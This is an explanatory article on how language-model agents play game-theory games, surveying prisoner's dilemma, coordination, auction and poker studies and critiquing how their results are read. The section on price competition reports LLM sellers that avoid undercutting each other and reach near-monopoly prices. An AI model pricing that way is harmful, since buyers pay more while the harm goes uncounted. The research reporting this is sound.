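# Cooperation and social dilemmas among language-model agents, measured against game theory

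## Games, payoffs and how language models are made to play them

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each party gets depends on everyone's choices. Economists apply it to price wars and auctions, and biologists apply it to animals competing for food. Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have used its simplest games to study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They describe a game to a model in words, ask for a choice, and compare that choice with what a rational, self-interested player would do and with what would be best for the whole group.

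How language models play games matters in practice because people increasingly let them act on their behalf, and a model that negotiates a price or shares computing time will meet agents with different goals. A *language-model agent* is a language model that receives a situation in text, chooses an action, and sees the result. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, divide such an agent into the model itself and a "harness", ordinary code that writes the prompts, reads the answers and keeps the records. In a game experiment, the harness also enforces the rules and keeps score.

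### One game in detail

In the prisoner's dilemma, two *players* each choose between two *actions*, cooperate and defect, without knowing what the other will choose. Each combination of actions gives each player a *payoff*, a number representing how good the outcome is for that player. The payoffs below come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for cooperation among language models. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the player who chooses the row.

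| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the table, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. Defecting earns 3 points instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is therefore a *dominant action*, meaning one that earns a player more than any alternative whatever the others do. Both players face the same choice, so if each looks after their own payoff, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

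A *strategy* is a complete plan for choosing actions. In a game played only once, it is either a single action or a set of probabilities, such as "cooperate with probability 0.3". If one player cooperates with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, weighting the payoffs in the four cells by their probabilities gives the first player an expected payoff of 2*q* + 1 − *p*. This payoff rises with *q*, which the other player controls, and falls as *p* rises, so the first player does best by never cooperating (*p* = 0).

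A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In symbols, a set of strategies *s* is an equilibrium if *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ′, *s*₋ᵢ) for every player *i* and every alternative *s*ᵢ′, where *u*ᵢ is the player's payoff and *s*₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of this game, because a player who deviates from it drops from 1 to 0. An equilibrium is stable but can still be a poor outcome for the players. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, since both players would get 2 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

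### Dilemmas, contests and meeting points

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known *social dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, either whatever the others do or once the player has reasoned through the others' incentives, yet all do better if all cooperate. Game theorists write *T* for the temptation payoff of a lone defector, *R* for the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* for the punishment for mutual defection and *S* for the "sucker's payoff" of a lone cooperator. Any two-player game with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* is a prisoner's dilemma. For repeated play, they usually add the condition 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so that players do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

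Larger groups have dilemmas too. In the public goods game of Tewolde and colleagues, three players each hold 1 point and either keep it or put it into a pot. The pot grows by half and the three share it equally, so a player gets back only half a point from the point they contribute. All three end with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 point if no one does.

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The standard example is matching pennies, where each player shows one side of a coin and the row player wins if the sides match. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) gives it to models with these payoffs:

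| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell the loser would rather have shown the other side, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. The only equilibrium has both players showing each side half the time. Cooperation has no meaning here because the payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so the players cannot increase their combined payoff.

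A *coordination game* is one in which players gain by matching their choices, so that no one wants to deviate once they have matched. In the game with the archaic name Battle of the Sexes, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used this version:

| | Football | Ballet |
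|---|---|---|
| **Football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both matched cells are equilibria, and the difficulty is settling on one. In a third equilibrium, each player picks their preferred evening with probability 10/17. The couple then misses each other slightly more than half the time and averages about 4.1 points each, which is worse than always giving in. A low score therefore means different things in different games. Two self-interested players who defect in a one-round prisoner's dilemma have made no mistake given their own goals, whereas a couple who end up at different venues have both lost something they wanted.

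A small change in payoffs can turn one kind of game into another. If a lone defector in the running prisoner's dilemma gets 1 point instead of 3, the game becomes a stag hunt, a coordination game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid of 121 games of this sort, which keeps the payoffs for mutual cooperation (*R*) and mutual defection (*P*) at 10 and 5 and varies the other two. One corner of the grid contains "harmony games", in which cooperating is the dominant action and there is no conflict.

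### Repeated play, and where the research came from

When the same players play a game repeatedly, a strategy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects in every later round. Such rules can make cooperation the better choice, because a player who defects now earns fewer points later. It matters a great deal whether the players know which round is the last, because if they do, they have a reason to defect in that round, then in the one before, and so on back to the first (backward induction).

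Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and received 14 entries the first time and 63 the second. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat won both tournaments. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, helped by a field of entries that suited it especially well. Meanwhile, economists had people play the same games for real rewards. The 121 games just mentioned come from an experiment at a Barcelona games festival in 2014, where more than 500 people earned lottery tickets for their points. John Horton and, separately, Gati Aher and colleagues brought language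 models into this research by giving GPT models one-round games about dividing money. In May 2023, the first version of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, moved on to repeated games, with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 playing one another.

### How an experiment runs

Most later studies keep the outline of that procedure:

1. The harness writes the payoff table out as sentences, one for each combination of choices, and gives the actions neutral names such as F and J.
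2. It adds a record of the earlier rounds, with each player's choices and points. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so this record is its whole memory of the game.
3. It asks for a choice, and sends each player's prompt separately so that neither model sees the other's answer.
4. It reads both answers, looks up the points, and adds the round to the record.
5. It goes back to step 2 until the game is over (after ten rounds, in the work of Akata and colleagues), and then usually starts a fresh game with an empty record.

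Each step leaves room for choices that affect the result, such as whether to use neutral names. Discussions of the prisoner's dilemma are common in the text that models learn from, and Cera Palatsi and colleagues noticed that words like "opponent" and "cooperate" led models to recite familiar scenarios instead of comparing the payoffs. But Tewolde and colleagues print an answer in which Gemini 3 Flash, given only A0 and A1 as action labels, still identifies the game as a classic prisoner's dilemma. For recent models, neutral labels probably remove the moral connotations of "cooperate" without hiding the game. Some researchers don't use them. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses the plain words Cooperate and Defect, and the prisoner's dilemma prompt in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* even states the Nash equilibrium,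 a confound that the paper discusses.

The order of the options can also distort results. Akata and colleagues tried several small open models that picked the first option more than 95% of the time. Such a model appears cooperative or selfish depending on which option the prompt lists first. Shuffling the labels or the order exposes the problem. The researchers dropped these models.

Studies also differ in how they ask a model for its move. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) ask for a single letter with no explanation. Tewolde and colleagues let most of their models reason first, then ask for a probability for each action. The harness draws the move from those probabilities because models are bad at choosing randomly. The format can matter a great deal with small models. Cera Palatsi and colleagues found that one-letter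 answers from Llama 3.1 8B looked almost random. A clear pattern appeared only after they let it write out an argument and had a second model extract the choice from the text. They also had the second model discard badly reasoned answers, and they chose the version of this filter that produced the most cooperation in games where cooperating is the only sensible choice. This is a fair way to reduce noise, but the resulting cooperation rates depend on the filter as well as the model.

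Models choose their words partly at random, so a single game is weak evidence of how a model plays. Pal and colleagues put each question to each model 50 times, and Cera Palatsi and colleagues played each game 20 times. Tewolde and colleagues ran each match-up only three times, so they base their conclusions on totals over more than 50,000 decisions. Akata and colleagues set the randomness to its minimum and varied the wording instead. When a game has several rounds, it is safer to count the whole game as one observation, because all its moves depend on a shared history.

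### Who sits on the other side

*Self-play* is a game among copies of one model, and *cross-play* is a game between different models. A model can also play with a partner that follows a script, such as tit-for-tat or a program that always defects.

Self-play is easy to set up, but its results can easily be misread because different strategies can produce identical records. Over ten rounds of the running prisoner's dilemma, two copies of tit-for-tat earn 20 points each, and so do two copies of a program that always cooperates. Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat loses the first round and defects from then on, finishing with 9 points to the partner's 12, while the unconditional cooperator finishes with 0 to the partner's 30. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference between self-play and play with other partners. In its game,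 six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a probability stated in the rules. The researchers ran the game with six copies of one model, with one model among five scripted partners, and with a mix of two models. With scripted partners, the best possible play can be computed. A player has three options in each of ten rounds, which gives 59,049 sequences of moves, and the researchers checked them all.

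Cross-play comes closer to a world in which many companies' models meet, but a model's score depends on which other models are in the field. A model that exploits gullible partners does well only if the field contains some, just as tit-for-tat benefited from the mix of original entries in Axelrod's tournament.

Pal and colleagues avoid having to choose an opponent for the model by asking it what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, which gives five probabilities of cooperating. If the order is first round, both cooperated, only the model cooperated, only the model defected, both defected, then tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) and grim trigger is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). From these numbers the researchers can calculate how the model would fare against any opponent. The method assumes that the model looks back only one round, but when the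 researchers showed it two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 used the older one as well.

### What a point is worth to a model

People in these experiments play for a reward. Akata and colleagues, for example, paid their 195 human participants a cent per point. A model receives nothing, and its payoff is just a number in a prompt. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) drops the conversion of points into currency from the human experiment it imitates, because models need no incentive to play. They don't, but nothing in the set-up gives them a reason to want points either. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) suggests that models' choices are only loosely tied to the payoffs. In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not affect play, because it leaves every comparison between payoffs unchanged.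 Yet five commercial models changed how much they cooperated, often in opposite directions.

Game theory assumes that a player's payoff captures everything the player cares about. Without that assumption the prisoner's dilemma need not be a dilemma. Here is the running game again, as it looks to a player with each of three different goals:

| Goal | Both cooperate | Only I cooperate | Only I defect | Both defect |
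|---|---|---|---|---|
| My own points | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| My lead over the other | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Our total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A player should defect if it wants the most points for itself or wants to finish ahead of the other player. If both players want to finish ahead, the game is zero-sum. Cooperating is the dominant action for a player who wants the highest combined total. A prompt that lists only the payoffs doesn't specify which goal to pursue, so the model has to supply one.

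When a prompt leaves the goal unstated, models infer one, but not always the one the researchers intended. In experiments by Cera Palatsi and colleagues, models often treated the games as contests and defected to beat the other player, even in harmony games, where defecting lowered their own scores. The researchers therefore added a statement that each player's prize depends only on that player's own points. Tewolde and colleagues tell every model to maximise its total points. The standard persona in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* combines two different goals, earning the highest long-term payoff and gaining an advantage over the opponent.

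Adding one sentence to the prompt can change how a model plays. In their basic prompt, Pal and colleagues tell the model that the final reward is the total number of points, but do not tell it to pursue that reward. With this prompt, all five of their models always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation. When the prompt also included "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o almost always defected, while GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept strategies that depend on the other player. Constant defection does not necessarily maximize a player's points. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 12 points in ten rounds of the running game, while steady cooperation earns 20.

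Huynh and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a game where the probability of catastrophe was zero, so paying into the pool only lost money. Their basic prompt names no goal, and four of five models still paid in. Replacing loaded words such as "disaster" with neutral ones did not reduce these contributions, but telling the models that only their own final cash payoff mattered reduced them for most models. So at least some of the contributions came from the lack of a stated goal rather than from bad reasoning. A cooperative move counts as an error against the Nash equilibrium only if the prompt has told the model to maximize its own points.

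## The claim that models compete well and cooperate badly

A common summary of this research is that language models compete well and cooperate badly. It goes back to Akata and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 scored well in the prisoner's dilemma and poorly in the Battle of the Sexes. Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that 25 models play competitive games similarly but differ greatly in how often they cooperate. Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites both results as signs that more capable models play closer to equilibrium.

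The two studies support different claims, though, and their results partly conflict. Akata and colleagues find that models do well in the prisoner's dilemma and poorly at coordination. Affonso finds that coordination is one of the things all models do about equally well, and that they differ in the prisoner's dilemma and related games. Both results can be summarized as "models compete well and cooperate badly" only because "cooperate" and "well" each have several meanings.

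### What "cooperate" and "well" can mean

Cooperating can mean coordinating, as when the couple in the Battle of the Sexes end up at the same venue, or resisting the temptation to defect in a social dilemma. It can also mean working in a team with one goal, where nobody gains from letting the others down and problems come from misunderstandings or duplicated work. A model could be good at one of these and bad at the others. Akata and colleagues mainly criticize GPT-4's coordination, Affonso's headline figures mostly concern the temptation to defect, and neither study looks at teams.

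Playing well can mean scoring high oneself, playing close to an equilibrium, or producing a high combined score. A model can do well by one of these measures and badly by another, as one match from Akata and colleagues shows. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 8 points, mutual defection gives each 5, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player gets nothing. They paired GPT-4 with a scripted partner that defects in the first round and cooperates in the remaining nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected in every later one. The second row of the table shows the result if it had forgiven the partner instead.

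| GPT-4 after the first round | GPT-4's points | Partner's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects every time (what it did) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Cooperates every time | 72 | 82 | 154 |

GPT-4 did well for itself, earning 18 points more than it would have by forgiving. It also played close to the equilibrium, which is to defect every time when the last round is known. But the pair earned 54 points less than they could have, a loss of about a third.

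### Where the claim comes from

Akata and colleagues had five models play 1,224 ten-round, two-player games from six families. They scored each model by dividing its points by the most it could have earned if both players had always made the choices that were best for it. GPT-4 scored 0.99 in "win–win" games, which have an obvious best choice, 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family, and 0.80 in the "biased" family, which includes the Battle of the Sexes. The other four models (Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models) scored lower, but their scores for these three families fell in the same order.

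These scores are hard to compare because the score a good pair of players can reach differs between games. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two players who always cooperate score 0.80 each, and two who always defect score 0.50. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players who take turns perfectly score 0.85 each. So the gap between 0.87 and 0.80 is weak evidence that GPT-4 was better at one kind of game than the other.

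The individual match-ups in the prisoner's dilemma show that GPT-4 was more unforgiving than selfish. It cooperated in all ten rounds with itself, with Llama 2, and with a program that always cooperates, even though it could have earned 100 points against that program instead of 80 by defecting. Averaged over all eight partners in the experiment, GPT-4 earned about 73 points a game, behind Claude 2 with 79 and a program that always defects with 80. That program scored so well partly because Llama 2 and one of the older OpenAI models cooperated no matter what their partners did.

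Small additions to the prompt made GPT-4 either defect more or cooperate more. When the researchers told it that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. When they pointed out that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again after its partner defected. In further tests, it played the last round like any other, so its defections probably didn't come from reasoning backwards from the end of the game.

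In the Battle of the Sexes, people who play repeatedly often settle into taking turns. Akata and colleagues therefore programmed a partner that alternates between the two evenings, starting with the one GPT-4 prefers. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round. The two matched in five rounds out of ten, so GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner 35, when both could have earned 85 by taking turns. Unlike defection in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4's play was not part of an equilibrium, since it could have earned more by changing its own choices alone. Taking turns is an equilibrium of the repeated game, because both players choosing the same evening is already an equilibrium of a single round. The result is therefore poor support for Teo's reading that capability pulls models toward equilibrium.

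GPT-4 did recognise that its partner was alternating. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards. When they showed it the same game as an outside observer, it did so from round 3. They then had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call "social chain-of-thought". With this prompt, GPT-4 alternated from round 5 and matched its partner in eight of the ten rounds. Two copies of GPT-4 with the new prompt matched in all ten rounds, but always on the first player's favourite, so one earned 100 points and the other 70.

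Having GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own also helped when its partners were human. In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched GPT-4's choices more often and earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly and people's scores stayed about the same.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier and are now outdated. GPT-4 answered without working through the problem first, whereas a reasoning model can include the prediction step in its reasoning. Newer models may well take turns where GPT-4 failed to, but GPT-4's results can't show whether they do.

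"Cooperate badly" is a poor description even of models from that period when they are compared with people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) collected fifteen studies that compare models with human players. In games that tempt players to defect, the models mostly cooperated more than people did. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, against 37% for humans. In Teo's table, models clearly did worse than people at working together only in the Battle of the Sexes.

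### Twenty-five models and 38 games

Affonso's study is much larger and includes models released up to early 2026. Its 38 games fall into eight categories. Ten games test cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Six test coordination. The four competitive games are three kinds of auction and Colonel Blotto, in which players divide their forces among several battlefields. The rest cover trust, fairness, bargaining, risk and strategic reasoning. Most games last ten rounds, and the models know this in advance. The data set contains 51,906 plays of these games and 826,990 decisions.

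The models scored similarly on some measures. In coordination games, their choices matched the other player's in 62% to 85% of rounds. An index of competitiveness ranged from 0.28 to 0.38, and a score for strategic depth, based on games that reward thinking several steps ahead, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. Affonso measures the spread by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth.

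Cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso takes 37% as typical of people in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. The table gives the rates for the three largest developers, with models in rough order of release.

| Developer | Cheaper models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
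| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Opus 4.5 70.4%, Sonnet 4.6 70.9%, Opus 4.6 71.5% |

Five models from four other developers fell between 20% and 49%. Among the cheaper models, OpenAI's became less cooperative with each generation while Google's became more so. Cooperation dropped eightfold from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini and tenfold between the two Nano models. Affonso reports a 33-fold drop at OpenAI, but that figure compares a Mini with a Nano, which is a smaller model. Affonso is also wrong to warn that a company making the Mini upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often, because GPT-4o Mini already defected about half the time.

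The frontier models don't continue either trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3 and almost as often as GPT-4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro. With only two or three models from each of these developers, a trend is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between releases. For the same reason, Affonso's finding that the developer is the best predictor of cooperation depends largely on Anthropic, whose four frontier models are within 2.5 percentage points of one another. OpenAI's and Google's models vary widely, and their ranges are nearly the same.

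The two columns of the table also come from different experiments. The 16 cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves and scripted partners such as tit-for-tat, playing each match-up five times. Frontier models are expensive to run, so the nine in the study played only scripted partners, once per match-up. Each of their rates is therefore based on 56 to 90 games, compared with 262 or more for the cheaper models.

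Affonso suggests that Anthropic's larger models cooperate more than Haiku because they are more capable, but Opus 4.6 also had more cooperative partners. Its partners cooperated in about 72% of rounds, and Haiku's in only about half. If Haiku had responded to its partners in the same way but they had been as cooperative as Opus's, its cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51% instead of 37%, which would close a little under half the gap between the two models. This calculation is rough because partners like tit-for-tat cooperate more with a player who cooperates, so Opus's own behavior explains some of its partners' cooperation.

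The large differences remain despite this problem. Among the cheaper models, which all had the same range of partners, cooperation rates varied from 1.5% to 56.8%, and among the frontier models from 23.0% to 71.5%. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated even with partners who had just cooperated. But these rates don't show that GPT-5 Nano plays badly. The sample prompt that Affonso prints gives the rules and payoffs but no goal, and versions that name a goal were not run at scale. Some of the spread may therefore come from models assuming different goals.

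### Agreement is not skill

A small spread shows only that the models play alike, so it is not enough to support Affonso's conclusion that "competitive rationality" converges. Suppose the best bid in an auction is the item's full value to the bidder. If every model bid half that value, the spread would be zero even though every model was wrong.

For the competitive games, Affonso records how much models bid, how those bids compare with the item's value to the bidder, and how much they vary. None of these shows who won or who earned the most. The right bid also depends on the auction's payment rule. A bidder should offer the item's full value if the winner pays the second-highest bid, but less if the winner pays their own bid. A single index of competitiveness across such games therefore doesn't measure how well the models played.

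The coordination score has a different weakness. It is the share of rounds in which the two players' choices match, averaged over games that include matching pennies, where correct play produces a match only half the time. In the Battle of the Sexes, one scripted partner always chooses one evening, another always chooses the other, and a third alternates. A player who picks the same evening every time matches these three in 100%, 0% and 50% of rounds, an average of 50% without any attempt to coordinate.

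Akata and colleagues had earlier used the same three scripts with GPT-4, which matched them in 60% of rounds on average across its two roles. The lowest coordination rate among Affonso's models is 62%, so the bottom of the "converged" range may be little better than GPT-4, which became the standard example of poor coordination. The top of the range, 85%, could reflect real improvement. But Affonso's average also includes easier games, such as stag hunts, and it can't show whether any model has learned to take turns.

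### Auctions and poker

Better evidence on competitive skill comes from games where researchers can compare a model's play with a known best strategy or a very strong opponent. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had models bid in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each of three bidders had a private value for the item, drawn at random from $0 to $49. A bidder's best bid is that value, whatever the others do, so any other bid is an error.

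All four older models in the main experiment bid too low on average, by $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, $1.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. People in such auctions tend to bid too high. GPT-4o seems to have used one rule for every auction. It bid between 82% and 88% of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid, although the best strategy is different in each case.

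Newer models have almost eliminated it. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the right bid by an average of 3 cents under the standard rules. But their skill can still depend on how the rules are worded. Zhu and colleagues described the same auction differently, saying that the winner pays a "price to win" set by the other bids. GPT-5 was unaffected, but Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. It had mistaken the game for an auction in which winners pay their own bid, and correctly calculated the equilibrium for that auction.

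The best bid in a second-price auction doesn't depend on what the opponents do. Poker is a harder test, because players must hide what they hold and infer what others hold. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against a program that approximates a Nash equilibrium. They adjusted the results for luck and measured them in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets in each hand. Every model lost. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice as many as a player who folds every hand. GPT-4o lost 65, the same as folding every hand, and GPT-5.3, the best model, lost 16. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands against their usual opponents.

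This is rapid progress over less than three years, and models released since that test in March 2026 have probably narrowed the gap further. But the models are still far from converging. GPT-5.4 lost 18 big blinds per 100 hands at its highest reasoning setting, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano lost 190. These results don't fit Affonso's prediction that models from different developers will be interchangeable in auctions and zero-sum games, at least when the models differ in size or in how long they reason.

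Six frontier models appear in both studies, which allows a rough check on whether competitive skill and cooperation go together.

| Model | Big blinds lost per 100 hands (Provost and colleagues) | Cooperation rate (Affonso) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 16 | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18 | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30 | 56.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 35.7% |

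The margins of error are too wide to rank the first four models at poker, but their cooperation rates range from 23% to 71.5%. This is better evidence than the coefficients of variation for one part of Affonso's thesis, that among strong models, skill at competing is a poor predictor of how readily a model cooperates. However, six models are a small sample, and the two studies may not have run them at the same reasoning settings.

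The poker results also don't show how much the models lose by being predictable. A program that plays an equilibrium strategy doesn't adapt to its opponent, so it takes advantage of losing moves but not predictable ones. Provost and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where always choosing rock breaks even against a perfectly random opponent but loses every time to one who notices the pattern. They found that the models vary their play too little and are probably easy to exploit. GPT-5.3 also made a more basic error, misreading its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits.

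The choice of opponent changes the verdict in the other direction too. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), GPT-4o and o4-mini lost to an algorithm that aims for equilibrium play, but GPT-4o beat two of three weaker programs. The paper also describes a "knowing–doing" gap, in which a model's actions depart from its reasoning. This resembles GPT-4's trouble in the Battle of the Sexes, where it could predict its partner's move but didn't act on the prediction. If these are the same problem, it isn't limited to cooperation.

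As in the Battle of the Sexes, help from outside the model can make up for some of this. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) built a program that looks up relevant advice in a library written by human experts and limits the model to reasonable moves. Neither the rules nor the models were strong on their own, but together they could compete with specialised poker programs, so the result reflects the added program as much as the model.

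### When a high score comes from not competing

In markets, a high payoff isn't always a sign of hard competition. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), models that set prices as rival sellers made high profits against standard learning algorithms. Against simple programs that undercut their rivals, they avoided a price war by setting a high price for the programs to respond to. When only language models competed, some groups ended near the price a monopolist would charge and others near the lower prices of the single-round Nash equilibrium, depending on how the researchers had set them up.

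The sellers that priced near the monopoly level earned the most profit by not undercutting one another. This is cooperation in the sense of the prisoner's dilemma, and it gives the sellers a high combined profit. Buyers lose money from the higher prices, but their losses aren't counted in the sellers' payoffs.

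## Dominant strategies and one-shot dilemmas

The clearest support for the claim that models cooperate badly comes from single-round social dilemmas. Game theory's advice is also firmest for these games, because a player can often find the best action without guessing what anyone else will do.

### Strict, weak and iterated dominance

One action *strictly dominates* another if it gives its player a higher payoff whatever the others do. In symbols, action *a* strictly dominates *a*′ for player *i*, whose payoff function is *u*ᵢ, if *u*ᵢ(*a*, *a*₋ᵢ) > *u*ᵢ(*a*′, *a*₋ᵢ) for every combination *a*₋ᵢ of the others' actions. Action *a* *weakly dominates* *a*′ if its payoff is never lower and is higher for at least one combination.

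Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and keeping one's point in the three-player public goods game are both strictly dominant. In each game, a player can identify the dominant strategy in one step of reasoning, using only their own payoffs.

Other games need *iterated dominance*. A player removes every dominated action, including the other players'. Actions that were not dominated in the full game may be dominated in the smaller one, so the player repeats the process until no dominated actions remain.

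In the trust game that Tewolde and colleagues use, an investor has already put $1 into a partner's business and decides whether to add another $4. The business multiplies the money by four. The partner, who doesn't see the investor's choice, decides whether to share the proceeds equally or keep them.

| | Partner shares | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Don't invest** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

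The investor has no dominant action, since investing is better if the partner shares and worse if the partner keeps everything. Keeping everything is dominant for the partner, who gets 20 instead of 10 if the investor invests and 4 instead of 2 if the investor holds back. Once the investor rules out sharing, investing yields 0 and holding back yields 4, so the investor holds back. Both end up with 4, though each would have received 10 if the investor had invested and the partner had shared.

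The second step depends on a belief about the partner. If the partner shares with probability *q*, investing yields 10*q* on average and not investing yields 4 + 2*q*, so investing is better when *q* is above one half. An investor may therefore put in the money out of trust rather than generosity.

The traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, takes three steps of reasoning to solve. In the version Tewolde and colleagues use, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. The table shows what one seller earns.

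| My price | Other chooses 2 | Other chooses 3 | Other chooses 4 | Other chooses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **3** | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **4** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **5** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

1. A price of 4 weakly dominates 5. They earn the same if the other seller chooses 2 or 3, but 4 earns more if the other chooses 4 (4 instead of 2) or 5 (6 instead of 5). Both sellers remove 5.
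2. With 5 gone, 3 weakly dominates 4. They earn the same against 2, but 3 earns more against 3 (3 instead of 1) and against 4 (5 instead of 4). Both sellers remove 4.
3. With only 2 and 3 left, 2 strictly dominates 3, earning 2 instead of 0 or 4 instead of 3.

Both sellers choose 2 and earn $2, although they could have earned $5 each.

Weak dominance is a less compelling reason to drop an action than strict dominance, because a seller who is sure that the other will choose 2 loses nothing by choosing 5 over 4. But the result doesn't depend on these ties, because a seller who picks 4 three-quarters of the time and 2 the rest of the time earns more on average than one who picks 5, whatever the other seller does.

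Each step after the first also needs a further assumption about the other seller. A seller can drop 5 from the table alone. Dropping 4 requires believing that the other seller has dropped 5, and dropping 3 requires believing that the other seller holds the same belief about the first. In the full game, 2 is not a dominant action, because the best reply to 5 is 4 and the best reply to 4 is 3. So a model's choice of 4 may be a best reply to an expected 5, whereas cooperating in a one-round prisoner's dilemma gives up a point whatever the other player does.

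### Six models told to maximise their points

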